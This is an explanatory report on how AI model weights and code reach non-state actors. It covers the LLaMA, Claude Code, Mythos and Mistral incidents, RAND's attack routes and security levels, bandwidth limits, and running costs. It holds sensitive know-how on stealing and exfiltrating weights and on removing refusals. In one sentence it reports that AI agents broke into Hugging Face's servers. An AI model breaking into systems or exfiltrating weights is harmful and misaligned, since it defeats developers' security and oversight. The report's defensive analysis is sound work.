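# The spread of advanced AI model weights and code to non-state actors, and how leaks are traced

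## What model weights and code are, and what it means for them to spread

An advanced AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a set of computer files. The largest files hold the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights, and the software and machines to run them, can use the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. Others keep them on guarded servers, but an employee's mistake or a break-in can still let them out. In either case, nobody can recall the copies, and criminal groups, terrorist groups or lone individuals may obtain one. When that happens or is suspected, governments and developers want to know what got out, what its holders can do with it, and where it came from.

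### Weights

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a very long series of calculations, and the weights are the numbers it multiplies and adds in them. The developer sets the weights by training the model, which means running examples through it one after another and adjusting the weights slightly each time to bring the outputs closer to the desired ones. NTIA's *AI Model Weights*, a 2024 background paper from an agency of the US Department of Commerce, notes that performance also depends on the training data and methods and on the architecture, meaning the layout of the calculations.

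Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes. That fits on a single portable drive and would take about three and a half hours to transfer over a connection of one gigabit per second. An earlier Moonshot model with one trillion weights, Kimi K2, took up 958.52 gigabytes when Willison (2025), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct*, measured it. K3 has 2.8 times as many weights but takes up only about 1.6 times the space, because it uses fewer bits per weight. K2's files work out at roughly eight bits per weight, while Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the documentation for the newer model, lists a four-bit format. Anyone holding a set of weights can round them off in a similar way, which engineers call quantization, so the same model may turn up in files of several sizes.

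Producing the weights is expensive. In a study of how developers could protect weights, the US research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both long since overtaken. A thief avoids these costs and, according to RAND, needs only two things besides the weights: computing power to run the model and the model's architecture, which the thief may be able to work out from the weights. RAND estimated that running the model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). This is only the running cost, so someone with K3's weights but no suitable machines would first have to buy or rent some.

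According to RAND, the size of model weights gives the defender one advantage, because a developer is more likely to notice or block a transfer of terabytes than of a short document. That advantage ends once the first copy leaves the guarded server, since anyone who has a copy can make another.

### Code

Code is the software used with the weights to train the model, run it, or let it act as an agent, which means using tools and working through a task in many steps. A holder can do quite different things with each.

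| Part | What it is | What a holder can do with it | What the holder still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers | Run the model, train it further, compress it, merge it with others, pass it on | The means to build it again from scratch |
| Inference code | Software that loads weights and computes outputs | Run any compatible weights | A model |
| Training code | Software that produces weights from data | Train a model, or borrow the methods for one | Data, computing power and engineers |
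| Agent software | Software that gives a model tools and keeps it on a long task | Attach it to a different model | A model |

A developer can release some parts of a model and withhold others, as Moonshot did with K3. It put the weights on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and, according to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, the code on GitHub, along with some training infrastructure. K3's documentation recommends inference engines for running the model and, separately, Moonshot's own agent program, Kimi Code. Moonshot did not release the training data, and NVIDIA, which also lists the model, marks both the data and the way Moonshot collected them as undisclosed. People who download K3 can run it and change it, but they cannot reproduce it. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes the same limit for any release that leaves out training code and data.

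The agent software looks like the easiest of these parts to replace. On two tests, K3 scored about the same with another agent program as with Moonshot AI's own, Kimi Code, so someone who had K3's weights but not Kimi Code would have lost almost nothing on those tests. On one of Moonshot's in-house coding tests, K3 scored 72.9 with Kimi Code and 73.7 with Claude Code, competitor Anthropic's agent program. On DeepSWE, a public test, it scored 67.5 with Kimi Code and 67.3 with mini-SWE-agent. Moonshot reported these results for its own model, and the choice of program may matter more on other kinds of task.

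Training code is worth most to somebody who can already train. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study, compare the two kinds of loss directly. A stolen weight file gives its holder a working capability at once. A stolen training method carries over from one generation of models to the next, which in some respects makes it more valuable than any single model, but only for a holder with the computing power, data and engineering talent to apply it. (A holder without them might sell it to someone better equipped.)

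Leaked code can be useful to small groups as well as to large companies and states. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some techniques for improving a finished model, such as small-scale further training or better agent software, are cheap enough for small teams or even individuals to use on models they can download freely. Leaks of weights and code also overlap, because weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them.

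### Five ways out

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. People can use a closed model only through services that its developer runs or licenses, usually a website or an API (a connection through which other software sends requests and receives answers). A closed model's weights may still be held in more than one place. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI said it kept such weights within OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, and gave everyone else API access.

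"Open source" is a stronger claim than "open weight" because it traditionally also covers the code, data and methods. People use the terms loosely. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes Kimi as both, whereas Willison observes that Kimi's developer, Moonshot, uses only "open weight" for K3. Moonshot's term fits better because the training data are secret and the licence requires businesses that host models for others, and have annual revenue above $20 million, to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use.

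Open release is the most straightforward of the five routes by which a model's abilities reach outsiders. According to NTIA, users can then adapt the model beyond what the developer intended and run it on their own machines, and the developer can neither monitor their use nor withdraw their access. Deleting the files from Hugging Face does not remove copies people have already downloaded. The French company Mistral AI released one model, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' computers so that no single party controls the distribution. NTIA does acknowledge that very large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can be sent legal demands to take them down.

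The second route is accidental exposure, in which a developer or someone it trusts leaves weights or code within reach of outsiders or reveals a method. A training trick, unlike terabytes of weights, can be disclosed in conversation, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name casual conversations and conference talks among the major risks. The twenty experts they consulted rated weaknesses in personnel and process as highly feasible for attackers of every skill level to exploit.

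Theft is the deliberate taking of files by an intruder or an insider. Theft and accidental exposure make up what people usually call a leak, which is any spread of weights or code that the developer did not authorise. News reports often leave unclear exactly what leaked. In autumn 2026 intruders got into Fireworks AI, a US company that runs models for other businesses. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, says they accessed "incomplete" model weights, while UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) refers to "partially created" models. These could be very different losses, because a model whose training is unfinished will usually run, though less well than the final version, while a set of weights with files missing will usually not run until somebody repairs it.

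The same break-in may also illustrate the fourth route, unauthorised use of a hosted model. An outsider gets hold of a password or key, then sends requests to the model at someone else's expense or sells the access. According to UA.News' *Cyberattack on Fireworks AI exposed Notion customers’ chats*, Fireworks suspects that its intruders were after this. 林 cites research by Google's threat analysts and its security firm Mandiant, which found that such fraud can run up costs of $100,000 in a day and that some organisations have lost as much as $1 million in total. Because the weights never leave the server, the host can in principle end the misuse by revoking its credentials and issuing new ones, as Fireworks did, but a developer whose weights have been stolen has no equivalent remedy.

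Distillation, the fifth route, means training one model on the outputs of another. It copies the original model's abilities but not its weights. *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reports that senior US officials accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distilling American models and called the practice stealing. It also acknowledges that outsiders do not know how much of the ability of Moonshot's Kimi came from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity.

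Open release always gives outsiders the developer's weights. Accidental exposure and theft do so only if the files that got out included weights, and unauthorised use never does. Distillation gives outsiders the weights of a new model that has some of the original's abilities. Somebody could also combine these routes by buying stolen access to a closed model, distilling it, and publishing the result. People who never used the original would then have a model with some of its abilities.

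### Non-state actors and companies

A non-state actor is a criminal group, a terrorist group or an individual not acting for a government. This definition excludes companies, although the phrase could literally include them, because they differ in important ways. Some companies have the computing power and staff to turn a leaked training method into a new model, which criminal groups rarely have. Companies also have addresses, customers and bank accounts, so licences, sanctions and export controls can affect what they do. And they are often intermediaries through which models reach non-state actors. Transformer raises concerns about Chinese developers partly because they tend to publish their weights, which it says risks spreading dangerous capabilities to non-state actors. That concern depends on distinguishing a developer such as Moonshot from the criminal groups that might use its weights.

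The line between non-state actors and governments is hard to draw in practice, since a government can hire criminals or knowingly let them operate. How skilled attackers are doesn't reliably show whom they work for. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues sort attackers by capability into five levels, from amateurs to the most capable national agencies. Their fourth level includes "state-supported or advanced actors", so a highly skilled private group and a government's contractors could both belong there.

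### Three questions of attribution

Attribution means establishing where a model came from and who caused it to spread. If a set of weights appears on a file-sharing site, the investigator has to find out which model it is, then which copy of that model it came from, and then who was responsible.

The weights may belong to a known model, a new one, or a derivative, which is a model made by changing another's weights through further training, compression or merging. Derivatives are common. CBS News counted more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face under the search term "abliterated", the usual label for models whose trained refusals somebody has removed. Asking a model for its name is not a reliable way to identify it. One Hugging Face user titled a post about Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 with the question "who are you?" and the reply "I am Claude". If the user reported it correctly, the model's weights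 would still not be Claude's if Moonshot had trained it on Claude's outputs, or if it had learned the phrase from text on the web or been instructed to answer that way, and any of these may have happened.

A developer may keep several identical copies of a closed model's weights. RAND considered five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, the public API, and installations on customers' premises. If a leaked file perfectly matches the developer's weights, an investigator can conclude that it came from one of these settings, but cannot tell which one unless the developer marked each copy differently beforehand. Tracing the source of an open-weight model's file is of little use because many parties have copies. On the day Willison wrote about K3's weights, seven providers were already offering the model through a single marketplace, OpenRouter.

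Even a marked copy can be traced only to a server or a recipient, and the recipient may have passed the file on, been careless with it, or been robbed. The first intrusion at Fireworks, in early October, involved the company's own internal credentials, so a record of which account opened a file would not have shown who was using the account. The company knew that the second intrusion, on 24 October, came through an outside cloud provider, but UNN reported that nobody had identified the culprits. The suspected financial motive narrows the field only a little, because so many people could share it. The culprit may also be an AI system, as in July 2026, when AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers.

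Investigators who know about a break-in may still not know what was taken. Fireworks reported no sign of access to customers' models in its first statement, then confirmed on 10 November that intruders had reached some weights. A group that claims to have stolen a particular model may have a different one, or a derivative of a model anyone could have downloaded, and investigators would still have to examine the weights to find out.

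## How weights and code have got out, and who could take them

In a 2024 study of model weight theft, RAND reported at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly. It cited LLaMA, a Meta model that leaked in March 2023, and a Mistral model nicknamed Miqu. Three more incidents followed in the spring of 2026, two at Anthropic and one at Mistral. These involved code or access to a model, and no leak of finished weights has been confirmed.

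### LLaMA, 2023

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion weights, and gave the model files to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the files on the message board 4chan. After that, anyone could download them, and Meta had no single host it could ask to remove them.

LLaMA soon became easier to run. Within about a week of the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published a program that ran the smaller versions on an ordinary laptop. Even the largest version took up only about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Meta had trained LLaMA only to continue a text, so the weights contained no trained refusals to remove. The main safeguard was the application process, which the leak bypassed.

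Meta did not publicly name whoever posted the files. Many researchers already had legitimate copies, so unmarked files would not have pointed to any one of them. The leak mattered less over time because Meta let the public download LLaMA's successor in July 2023, and the open-weight models of 2026 are far more capable than either.

### The Claude Code source, March 2026

Anthropic accidentally released the source code of Claude Code, its agent program for software developers, through a packaging mistake. On 31 March 2026 it published a routine update on npm, a public registry from which developers download software. According to *Weaponizing Trust Signals*, an analysis of the incident by the security company Trend Micro, the update contained a 59.8-megabyte source map, a file that programmers use to trace a compressed program back to its original code. Anthropic's build tool creates such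 a file by default, and nobody had added a rule to leave it out. Everyone who installed that version therefore received about 512,000 lines of original code.

Within hours, people had copied the code to thousands of repositories (project folders) on GitHub. Anthropic withdrew the faulty version and sent takedown notices under US copyright law, some of which also affected legitimate repositories. The notices could not remove copies people had already downloaded.

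Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, explained that the leak exposed the "harness", the agent software around the model, which also sets some of the limits on the model's behaviour. The leak did not include any model's weights. Competitors could study the harness to improve their own products and to learn about Anthropic's plans, since Trend Micro found references to unreleased models and to a mode in which Claude Code would run continuously in the background. The code also contained a defence against distillation, which competitors can look out for now that they can read about it. This defence puts fake tool definitions into the traffic to spoil the data for competitors who train on it.

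A criminal group probably gained less, because anyone could already install Claude Code as a finished program. The source code adds knowledge of the program's weak points. Trend Micro warned that attackers could search the code for vulnerabilities, and Roy Paz, a researcher at the security company LayerX, told Nolan that details of Anthropic's internal systems might help sophisticated attackers work around safeguards.

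Other criminals profited from the leak without using the leaked code. Trend Micro found that by 1 April they had set up GitHub repositories that supposedly contained the source code but delivered malware, including a program that steals passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Some of these pages appeared near the top of Google's results. The criminals had been running the same scheme since February under the names of more than 25 other products, and then added Claude Code. Trend Micro identified 104 repositories created with related keywords in the week after the leak, and confirmed that two of them were distributing malware. People who collect supposed leaks to examine them also risk downloading malware.

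Finding the source of this leak was easy. Anthropic confirmed the leak the same day and blamed human error. Paz thought somebody had taken a shortcut that bypassed the normal release safeguards, but Anthropic denied this. An early version of Claude Code had exposed its code in a similar way in February 2025. Nolan reports that only days before the March leak, Anthropic had also left close to 3,000 files publicly accessible, including a draft announcement of a powerful new model called Mythos.

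### Unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic considered Mythos capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks, so in April 2026 it gave a preview version to a limited number of companies for testing. According to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), a few people in a private online forum got access on the day Anthropic announced the plan. Reuters and the other press accounts all rely on a Bloomberg report of 21 April.

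The group gained access to the model, which Anthropic had deliberately kept from the public, but never had its weights, although Fortune (2026) calls the model "leaked". One member worked as a third-party contractor for Anthropic, which gave the group part of what it needed. The group also had to guess where the model was, and The Next Web reports that it worked out the web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for other models. Fortune adds that knowledge of Anthropic's practices came from an earlier leak, in which other hackers had broken into Mercor, a startup that works on AI training.

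The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which is good evidence that it had access to Mythos. The evidence of how it used the model is weaker. Bloomberg's source said the group had used Mythos regularly but not for cybersecurity, and a demonstration cannot confirm that. The Next Web describes the group's forum as devoted to gathering intelligence on unreleased models, so curiosity is a plausible motive.

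Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the company had no indication that the activity had gone any further. Anthropic's statement doesn't make clear whether it had detected the group that reportedly gained access before journalists did. Fortune reported that the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story.

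Unlike Meta, Anthropic could block the users once it knew how they were getting in, and if it kept records, it could check what they had asked for. The contractor connection also considerably narrowed the search for the source, although the reports did not name anyone.

### The Mistral repositories, May 2026

The attack on Mistral came through third-party software. In May 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP tampered with TanStack, a collection of free software for building user interfaces, so that it stole passwords and keys from developers who installed it. The attack included a worm, a program that spreads by itself.

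Mistral (2026) confirmed in a security advisory that the attack had reached one developer's device and that the worm had led to the publication of tampered versions of Mistral's software packages. Customers use these packages to connect their programs to Mistral's models. The versions on npm did not work as the attackers intended because they called for a missing file. A version on PyPI, a similar registry for Python, did work and collected credentials from Linux machines. GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026), a vulnerability database entry, dates the start of the npm exposure to 22:45 UTC on 11 May. Mistral had removed all the tampered versions by the early hours of 12 May.

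TeamPCP claimed to have taken much more. According to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, the group asked $25,000 or a reasonable offer for about 450 repositories, some five gigabytes in all. It said the files contained code for training, fine-tuning, testing and running models. It promised to sell to only one buyer, invited Mistral to be that buyer, and threatened to publish everything if nobody bought the files within a week. A buyer would have had no way to check that TeamPCP had deleted its own copy.

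Mistral confirmed only part of this. In a statement to the news site BleepingComputer, quoted by TechRadar, it acknowledged that the intruders had compromised a codebase management system, which stores and organises code. It said that the affected data were not part of its core code repositories, and that the intruders had not compromised its hosted services, its users' data or its research and testing environments. The advisory reports no impact on Mistral's infrastructure and does not mention stolen repositories, so Apostol, in *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach*, described the theft as unverified.

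The sellers also published a list of file names. Hackread's *TeamPCP Claims Sale of Mistral AI Repositories Amid Mini Shai-Hulud Attack* reproduced it, including names such as "mistral-inference-private" and "mistral-finetune-internal", but found no public evidence at the time that the files came from Mistral's internal systems. The list alone is weak evidence, because anyone can invent file names. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that catalogues hacking groups, lists Mistral among the victims from whom TeamPCP stole source code, citing the security company Flashpoint. This listing and Mistral's own statement make it likely that some code was stolen. The figure of 450 repositories and the description of their contents still come only from the sellers.

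The five gigabytes on offer equal about 0.3 percent of the Kimi K3 download, so the files could not have included the weights of a model that large, though a small model would fit. If the description was accurate, the buyer would have gained methods and software rather than a working model.

TeamPCP identified itself, as thieves often have to when they want to sell what they stole, but investigators cannot tell from a group's name who its members are. It is also unclear whether the group was targeting Mistral in particular. The Hacker News lists OpenAI and the software company Grafana Labs among the others affected by the TanStack attack, and a worm of this kind reaches anyone who installs the tampered software.

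### Has anyone stolen a closed frontier model?

None of these incidents is a publicly confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights. Only the LLaMA leak gave a complete set of weights to people the developer had not approved, and Meta was already sharing that model with researchers. Miqu had also gone to a Mistral customer before it leaked. The break-ins at Fireworks AI come closer to a theft of closed weights, but the press described those weights as incomplete.

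This is weak evidence that no such theft has happened. RAND points out that the public hears about only some attacks, and that the most advanced intruders usually remain undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-funded state attacks they knew about had never become public. The lack of public reports is probably stronger evidence against theft by criminals who want to sell, because they have to advertise. A state, or a criminal group that wanted a model for its own use, would have every reason to keep the theft secret.

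### Thirty-eight ways to steal weights

RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, examines who could steal model weights and what it would take to stop them. RAND interviewed about thirty specialists from AI companies, the security industry and government, and compiled 38 attack routes in nine categories. It included a route if it found evidence that the route had worked in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely to work, or if several experts vouched for real cases that were not public.

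Many of the routes are also used in ordinary computer crime. An attacker can exploit a flaw in a developer's software, trick an employee into giving up a password, or find a misconfigured system. An attacker can also go through a supplier, bribe or blackmail an insider, or plant someone as a job applicant. RAND also considers physical intrusion, up to a military takeover of the building. A few routes are specific to AI, including distillation and attempts to reconstruct a model's weights from its answers.

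Some of these methods are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device. It also cites the break-in at LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. The software's maker had issued a fix more than two years earlier.

The incidents of 2023 to 2026 fit RAND's list. LLaMA presumably leaked through someone with approved access. The Claude Code leak was a configuration error, the Mythos group relied on a contractor and a vendor, and TeamPCP reached Mistral through third-party code. None of these incidents required the methods of a major intelligence agency. The routes are largely independent, so a developer with excellent defences against software flaws can still lose its weights through a less secure copy elsewhere.

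Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later applied the same approach to training methods and other know-how and identified 44 routes. Six were new, including looking over someone's shoulder at a screen, drawing a researcher into conversation, and approaching a former employee.

### Five classes of attacker

RAND sorts attackers into five classes, operational capacity (OC) 1 to 5, by what they can put into a single operation. It pairs each class with a security level (SL) designed to withstand it.

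| Class | People and time | Budget for the operation | Examples | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months; also insiders | Up to $1 million | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | SL3 |
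| OC4 | A hundred specialists, for a year, with access to state resources | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies | SL4 |
| OC5 | A thousand specialists, for years, with state infrastructure built up over decades | Up to $1 billion | The top priorities of the most capable states | SL5 |

Non-state actors fall mainly into the first three classes. The third includes both disgruntled employees and criminal organisations. An employee has much less money and skill than a criminal group but already has access to the systems, and RAND found that defending against either costs about the same. The third class also includes organisations that carry out industrial espionage, some of which are companies.

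A private group could in principle reach the fourth class, since RAND defines the classes by capacity and gives the examples only as illustrations. But it would be difficult, because that class has state resources such as legal protection and the ability to intercept communications, in addition to $10 million and a hundred specialists. A criminal group with all of these would almost certainly have a government behind it or at least on its side.

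RAND's experts scored how feasible each of the 38 routes was for each class of attacker. Eight routes were likely out of reach for the first three classes but feasible for the fourth or fifth, which leaves as many as 30 that an attacker without a state's resources might be able to use. The experts assumed that the target was an average technology company with only the most common protections, and they scored the most capable attacker in each class, so the results do not show that a typical criminal group could steal from a leading AI developer.

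In another respect, the scores may understate the danger, because each refers to a single operation. If twenty criminal groups each make one independent attempt with a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 percent. There are many more criminal groups and lone hackers than top intelligence agencies, and a developer has to withstand all of them.

The boundaries between the classes may also be moving. The team that wrote the RAND report warns in an essay for IFP, a US think tank, that AI models will increasingly help attackers who have few resources. RAND defines the classes by an operation's staff, duration and budget. If AI agents can do some of the work of ten experienced professionals, a much smaller group could carry out an operation that RAND would have put in the third class in 2024.

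### Five security levels

At SL1 a developer follows basic good practice, such as requiring more than a password to log in and recording who opens sensitive files. At SL2 the developer applies such measures thoroughly, encrypts weights whenever they are moved, keeps them off employees' own devices and brings in outsiders to test the defences. RAND warns that insiders remain one of the biggest risks even at SL2, because it is not designed to stop them.

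At SL3, fewer of a developer's own staff have access to the weights, and those who do must go through software that lets them use the weights but makes copying difficult. The most sensitive actions require more than one person's approval. RAND also calls for two independent layers of security, because it assumes an attacker will eventually get through one.

SL4 no longer relies on software alone for the most important protections, because a state's hackers may know about flaws nobody else has discovered. Limits on outgoing data, for instance, must be built into the hardware. SL5 keeps weights on a completely isolated network except when customers are using the model. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Even if someone did, RAND says only that the system "could plausibly be claimed" to withstand most top-priority operations by the most capable states. An essay for IFP by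 the same authors proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed increasingly about higher levels. Some thought SL3 was sufficient against every attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also insisted that at most a few tens of people should have access to the weights, but others considered such a drastic cut unnecessary or impractical. The important disagreement for non-state actors is the narrower one about the details of SL3 and whether that standard should be somewhat higher or lower.

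RAND did not intend the levels as a formal standard, and a developer can't earn a certificate for meeting one. Anthropic has used its own scale. In May 2025 it announced a set of protections called ASL-3, including measures to protect weights against non-state attackers. Certain actions now needed two people's authorisation, and the company restricted which software could run on employees' devices. It acknowledged that the first version would "almost certainly" not be perfect. Under the scaling policy then in force, Anthropic had to assess whether a model was "highly protected against non-state attackers" trying to steal its weights.

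If that assessment was right, Anthropic's protection in 2025 was roughly comparable to SL3, at least against outsiders. The comparison is rough because RAND's third class includes a developer's own employees, and a senior researcher can pose a very different threat from a criminal group. Anthropic also assessed its own security. It replaced the policy with a new version in February 2026, so the earlier commitment is weak evidence of how secure its weights are now, and it doesn't show how secure other leading laboratories are.

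### Limiting how fast data can leave

One of the measures Anthropic adopted limits how fast data can leave its servers. Because model weights are so large, the limit makes them slower to steal and gives the developer more time to notice a theft.

The time a transfer takes is the file's size in bits divided by the connection's speed in bits per second. One terabyte is eight trillion bits, so it takes about 22 hours to transfer at 100 megabits (100 million bits) per second and about 93 days at 1 megabit per second. The developer therefore has about three months to catch the slower transfer, but a thief who starts the faster one on a Friday evening will have finished by Saturday night, perhaps before anyone has looked into an alert.

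The same calculation gives very different results for the files that people took, or said they took, in 2026.

| What leaves | Size | At 100 megabits per second | At 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights the size of Kimi K3's | 1.56 terabytes | About 35 hours | About 144 days |
| The files TeamPCP offered for sale | About 5 gigabytes | About 7 minutes | About 11 hours |
| The file containing Claude Code's source | 59.8 megabytes | About 5 seconds | About 8 minutes |

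These times assume that the thief sends the weights as they are. An intruder with enough control of the servers could round the weights off first. Reducing each weight from sixteen bits to four, for example, would cut the 93 days to about 23, but the model would perform somewhat worse.

Bandwidth limits only help if someone monitors the traffic. Anthropic's account of its ASL-3 protections describes systems that block suspicious traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. Anthropic expected its limits to become low enough over time that a thief would find it very difficult to get weights out unnoticed, even after taking over much of the company's network, which implies that they were not yet that low in May 2025.

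RAND's experts had a heated argument about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and almost free of side effects, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. One difficulty is that a model has to send its answers to users. At four or five bytes per token, 1 megabit per second can carry between 25,000 and 30,000 tokens of text a second, enough to serve several hundred people at once. But a popular chatbot has many more users, and images and video take up far more space than text. The developer also sometimes has to move weights between its own data centres, and if it opens a faster connection to do this, a thief may be able to use it too.

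A limit on outgoing data does not protect copies held elsewhere. Intruders at Fireworks reached weights on that company's systems, where any limits set by the original developer would not have applied. An insider may also be able to avoid the network by copying the files to a portable drive, which is why RAND's highest security level includes strict rules on what even authorised staff can carry out of the room.

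It also does not protect code, or a training method that a researcher can explain in conversation. As the table shows, even a very strict limit would have delayed the transfer of the Claude Code source by only eight minutes, and Anthropic published that file itself.

Finally, the limit cannot stop people from using a model without authorization. The group that got into Mythos received answers over the same kind of connection as Anthropic's legitimate testers, and the volume of data need not have looked unusual. The limit cannot stop distillation either, because the developer's servers are supposed to send every answer that a distiller collects.

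## What it takes to run, adapt or build an advanced model

One copy of an advanced model fits on a single large server, and running many copies takes many servers. Further training to change the model takes more machines for a shorter time, and training a new model from scratch costs far more than any of these. The table gives rough figures for a model with about one trillion weights, the size of Moonshot's Kimi K2, at November 2026 prices. An accelerator is a chip designed for AI calculations, usually a graphics processor (GPU) from NVIDIA.

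| Task | Hardware | Cost of computing | Staff (rough guess) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running one copy | One server with eight accelerators | $23,000 to $27,000 a month | One engineer |
| Running 1,000 agents at once | About 16 such servers | About $370,000 a month | A few engineers |
| Further training | Eight to a few hundred accelerators, for hours or days | Up to tens of thousands of dollars per attempt | One to several specialists |
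| Training from nothing | Thousands of accelerators for months | $12 million to $55 million for the final run, several times more with experiments | A hundred or more |

### Fitting the model into memory

An accelerator works quickly only on weights held in its own memory, so the size of the model determines how many accelerators it needs. The sum is:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8 + working memory

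One trillion weights, usually called parameters in descriptions of models, take up 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits each and 500 gigabytes at 4 bits. Working memory mostly holds intermediate results for the text the model is processing, so that the software does not have to recompute them for every new token. It grows with the length of the text and the number of users. Newer designs need less of it. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger V4 model needs only a tenth as much memory for these results as its predecessor V3.2 for a text of one million tokens.

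In November 2026, Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* put the median hourly rent at $3.92 for NVIDIA's H100, $4.61 for its newer H200 and $9.32 for its B300. Accelerators usually come in servers of eight, and at the median rate, renting eight H100s for a month (about 730 hours) costs about $22,900.

| Bits per weight | Size of one trillion weights | A server that holds them | Left for working memory | Monthly rent |
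|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,000 gigabytes | Eight B300s (2,304 gigabytes) | 304 gigabytes | About $54,400 |
| 8 | 1,000 gigabytes | Eight H200s (1,128 gigabytes) | 128 gigabytes | About $26,900 |
| 4 | 500 gigabytes | Eight H100s (640 gigabytes) | 140 gigabytes | About $22,900 |

The figures for a real model of this size are close to the calculation. Local AI Master, a website for people who run models themselves, puts Kimi K2.6 at about 520 gigabytes in a 4-bit format and lists eight H100s or four B200s as suitable hardware. Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, is too big for eight H200s but fits on eight of the newest chips, and NVIDIA tested it on eight GB300s. At the B300 price, eight chips would also cost about $54,400 a month.

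Rents vary a lot between providers. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis, in its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, gives $2.82 an hour for an H100, or about $16,500 a month for eight. Its index includes contract prices, which tend to be lower. Amazon's cloud business lists a server of eight at $47.757 an hour, or about $34,900 a month, according to IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). Somebody who doesn't want a cloud provider to have records of their use can buy the chips instead. IntuitionLabs reported a price of $31,000 for a new H100 in August 2026, so eight would cost $248,000, excluding the server and electricity. That is about seven to fifteen months' rent at the rates above. A patient user can also keep most of the weights in ordinary computer memory, which is much cheaper and much slower.

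People who are content with a smaller model don't need a server. Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of the research institute Epoch AI found in 2025 that a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. In July 2025, for example, LG's EXAONE 4.0, with 32 billion weights, scored 74.0 on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75.0 seven months before. Epoch warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the real lag may be longer. The data also end in August 2025 and come from question answering and chat, so they provide little evidence about long tasks in which a model works as an agent.

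### Why computation depends on active weights

Most of the largest open-weight models are mixture-of-experts models. In most layers, the developer divides the weights into groups called experts. For each token, a router scores all the experts, and the model uses only those with the highest scores. *GC-MoE K3* (2026), a paper on running Kimi K3 efficiently, reports that K3's router picks 16 of 896 experts, and that two more experts process every token. Only 104 billion of K3's 2.8 trillion weights are therefore active for each token.

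For each token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per active weight. K3 therefore needs about 208 billion operations per token. If it used all 2.8 trillion of its weights, it would need 5.6 trillion, or 27 times as many. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Kimi K2 has 32.6 billion active weights, so it needs about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with that many weights in total.

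The design does not reduce the memory needed, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them must stay in memory. When K3 is split across eight accelerators, each holds 112 of the 896 experts in a layer. A person who acquires such a model must therefore spend a lot to get started, but little on each answer after that.

### From one copy to thousands

A single loaded copy can work on many requests at once. *DeepSeek-V4-Flash on AMD gfx90a* (2026) reports running the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model, which has 284 billion weights, 13 billion of them active, on one server with four older AMD accelerators. The server produced about 89 tokens per second for one request and 1,327 in total for 64 simultaneous requests. Each of the 64 ran at less than a quarter of the single-request speed, but total output was about 15 times as high, mainly because the chips spend much of their time reading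 weights from memory, and one reading can serve several requests. At the higher rate, the server would produce about 115 million tokens a day.

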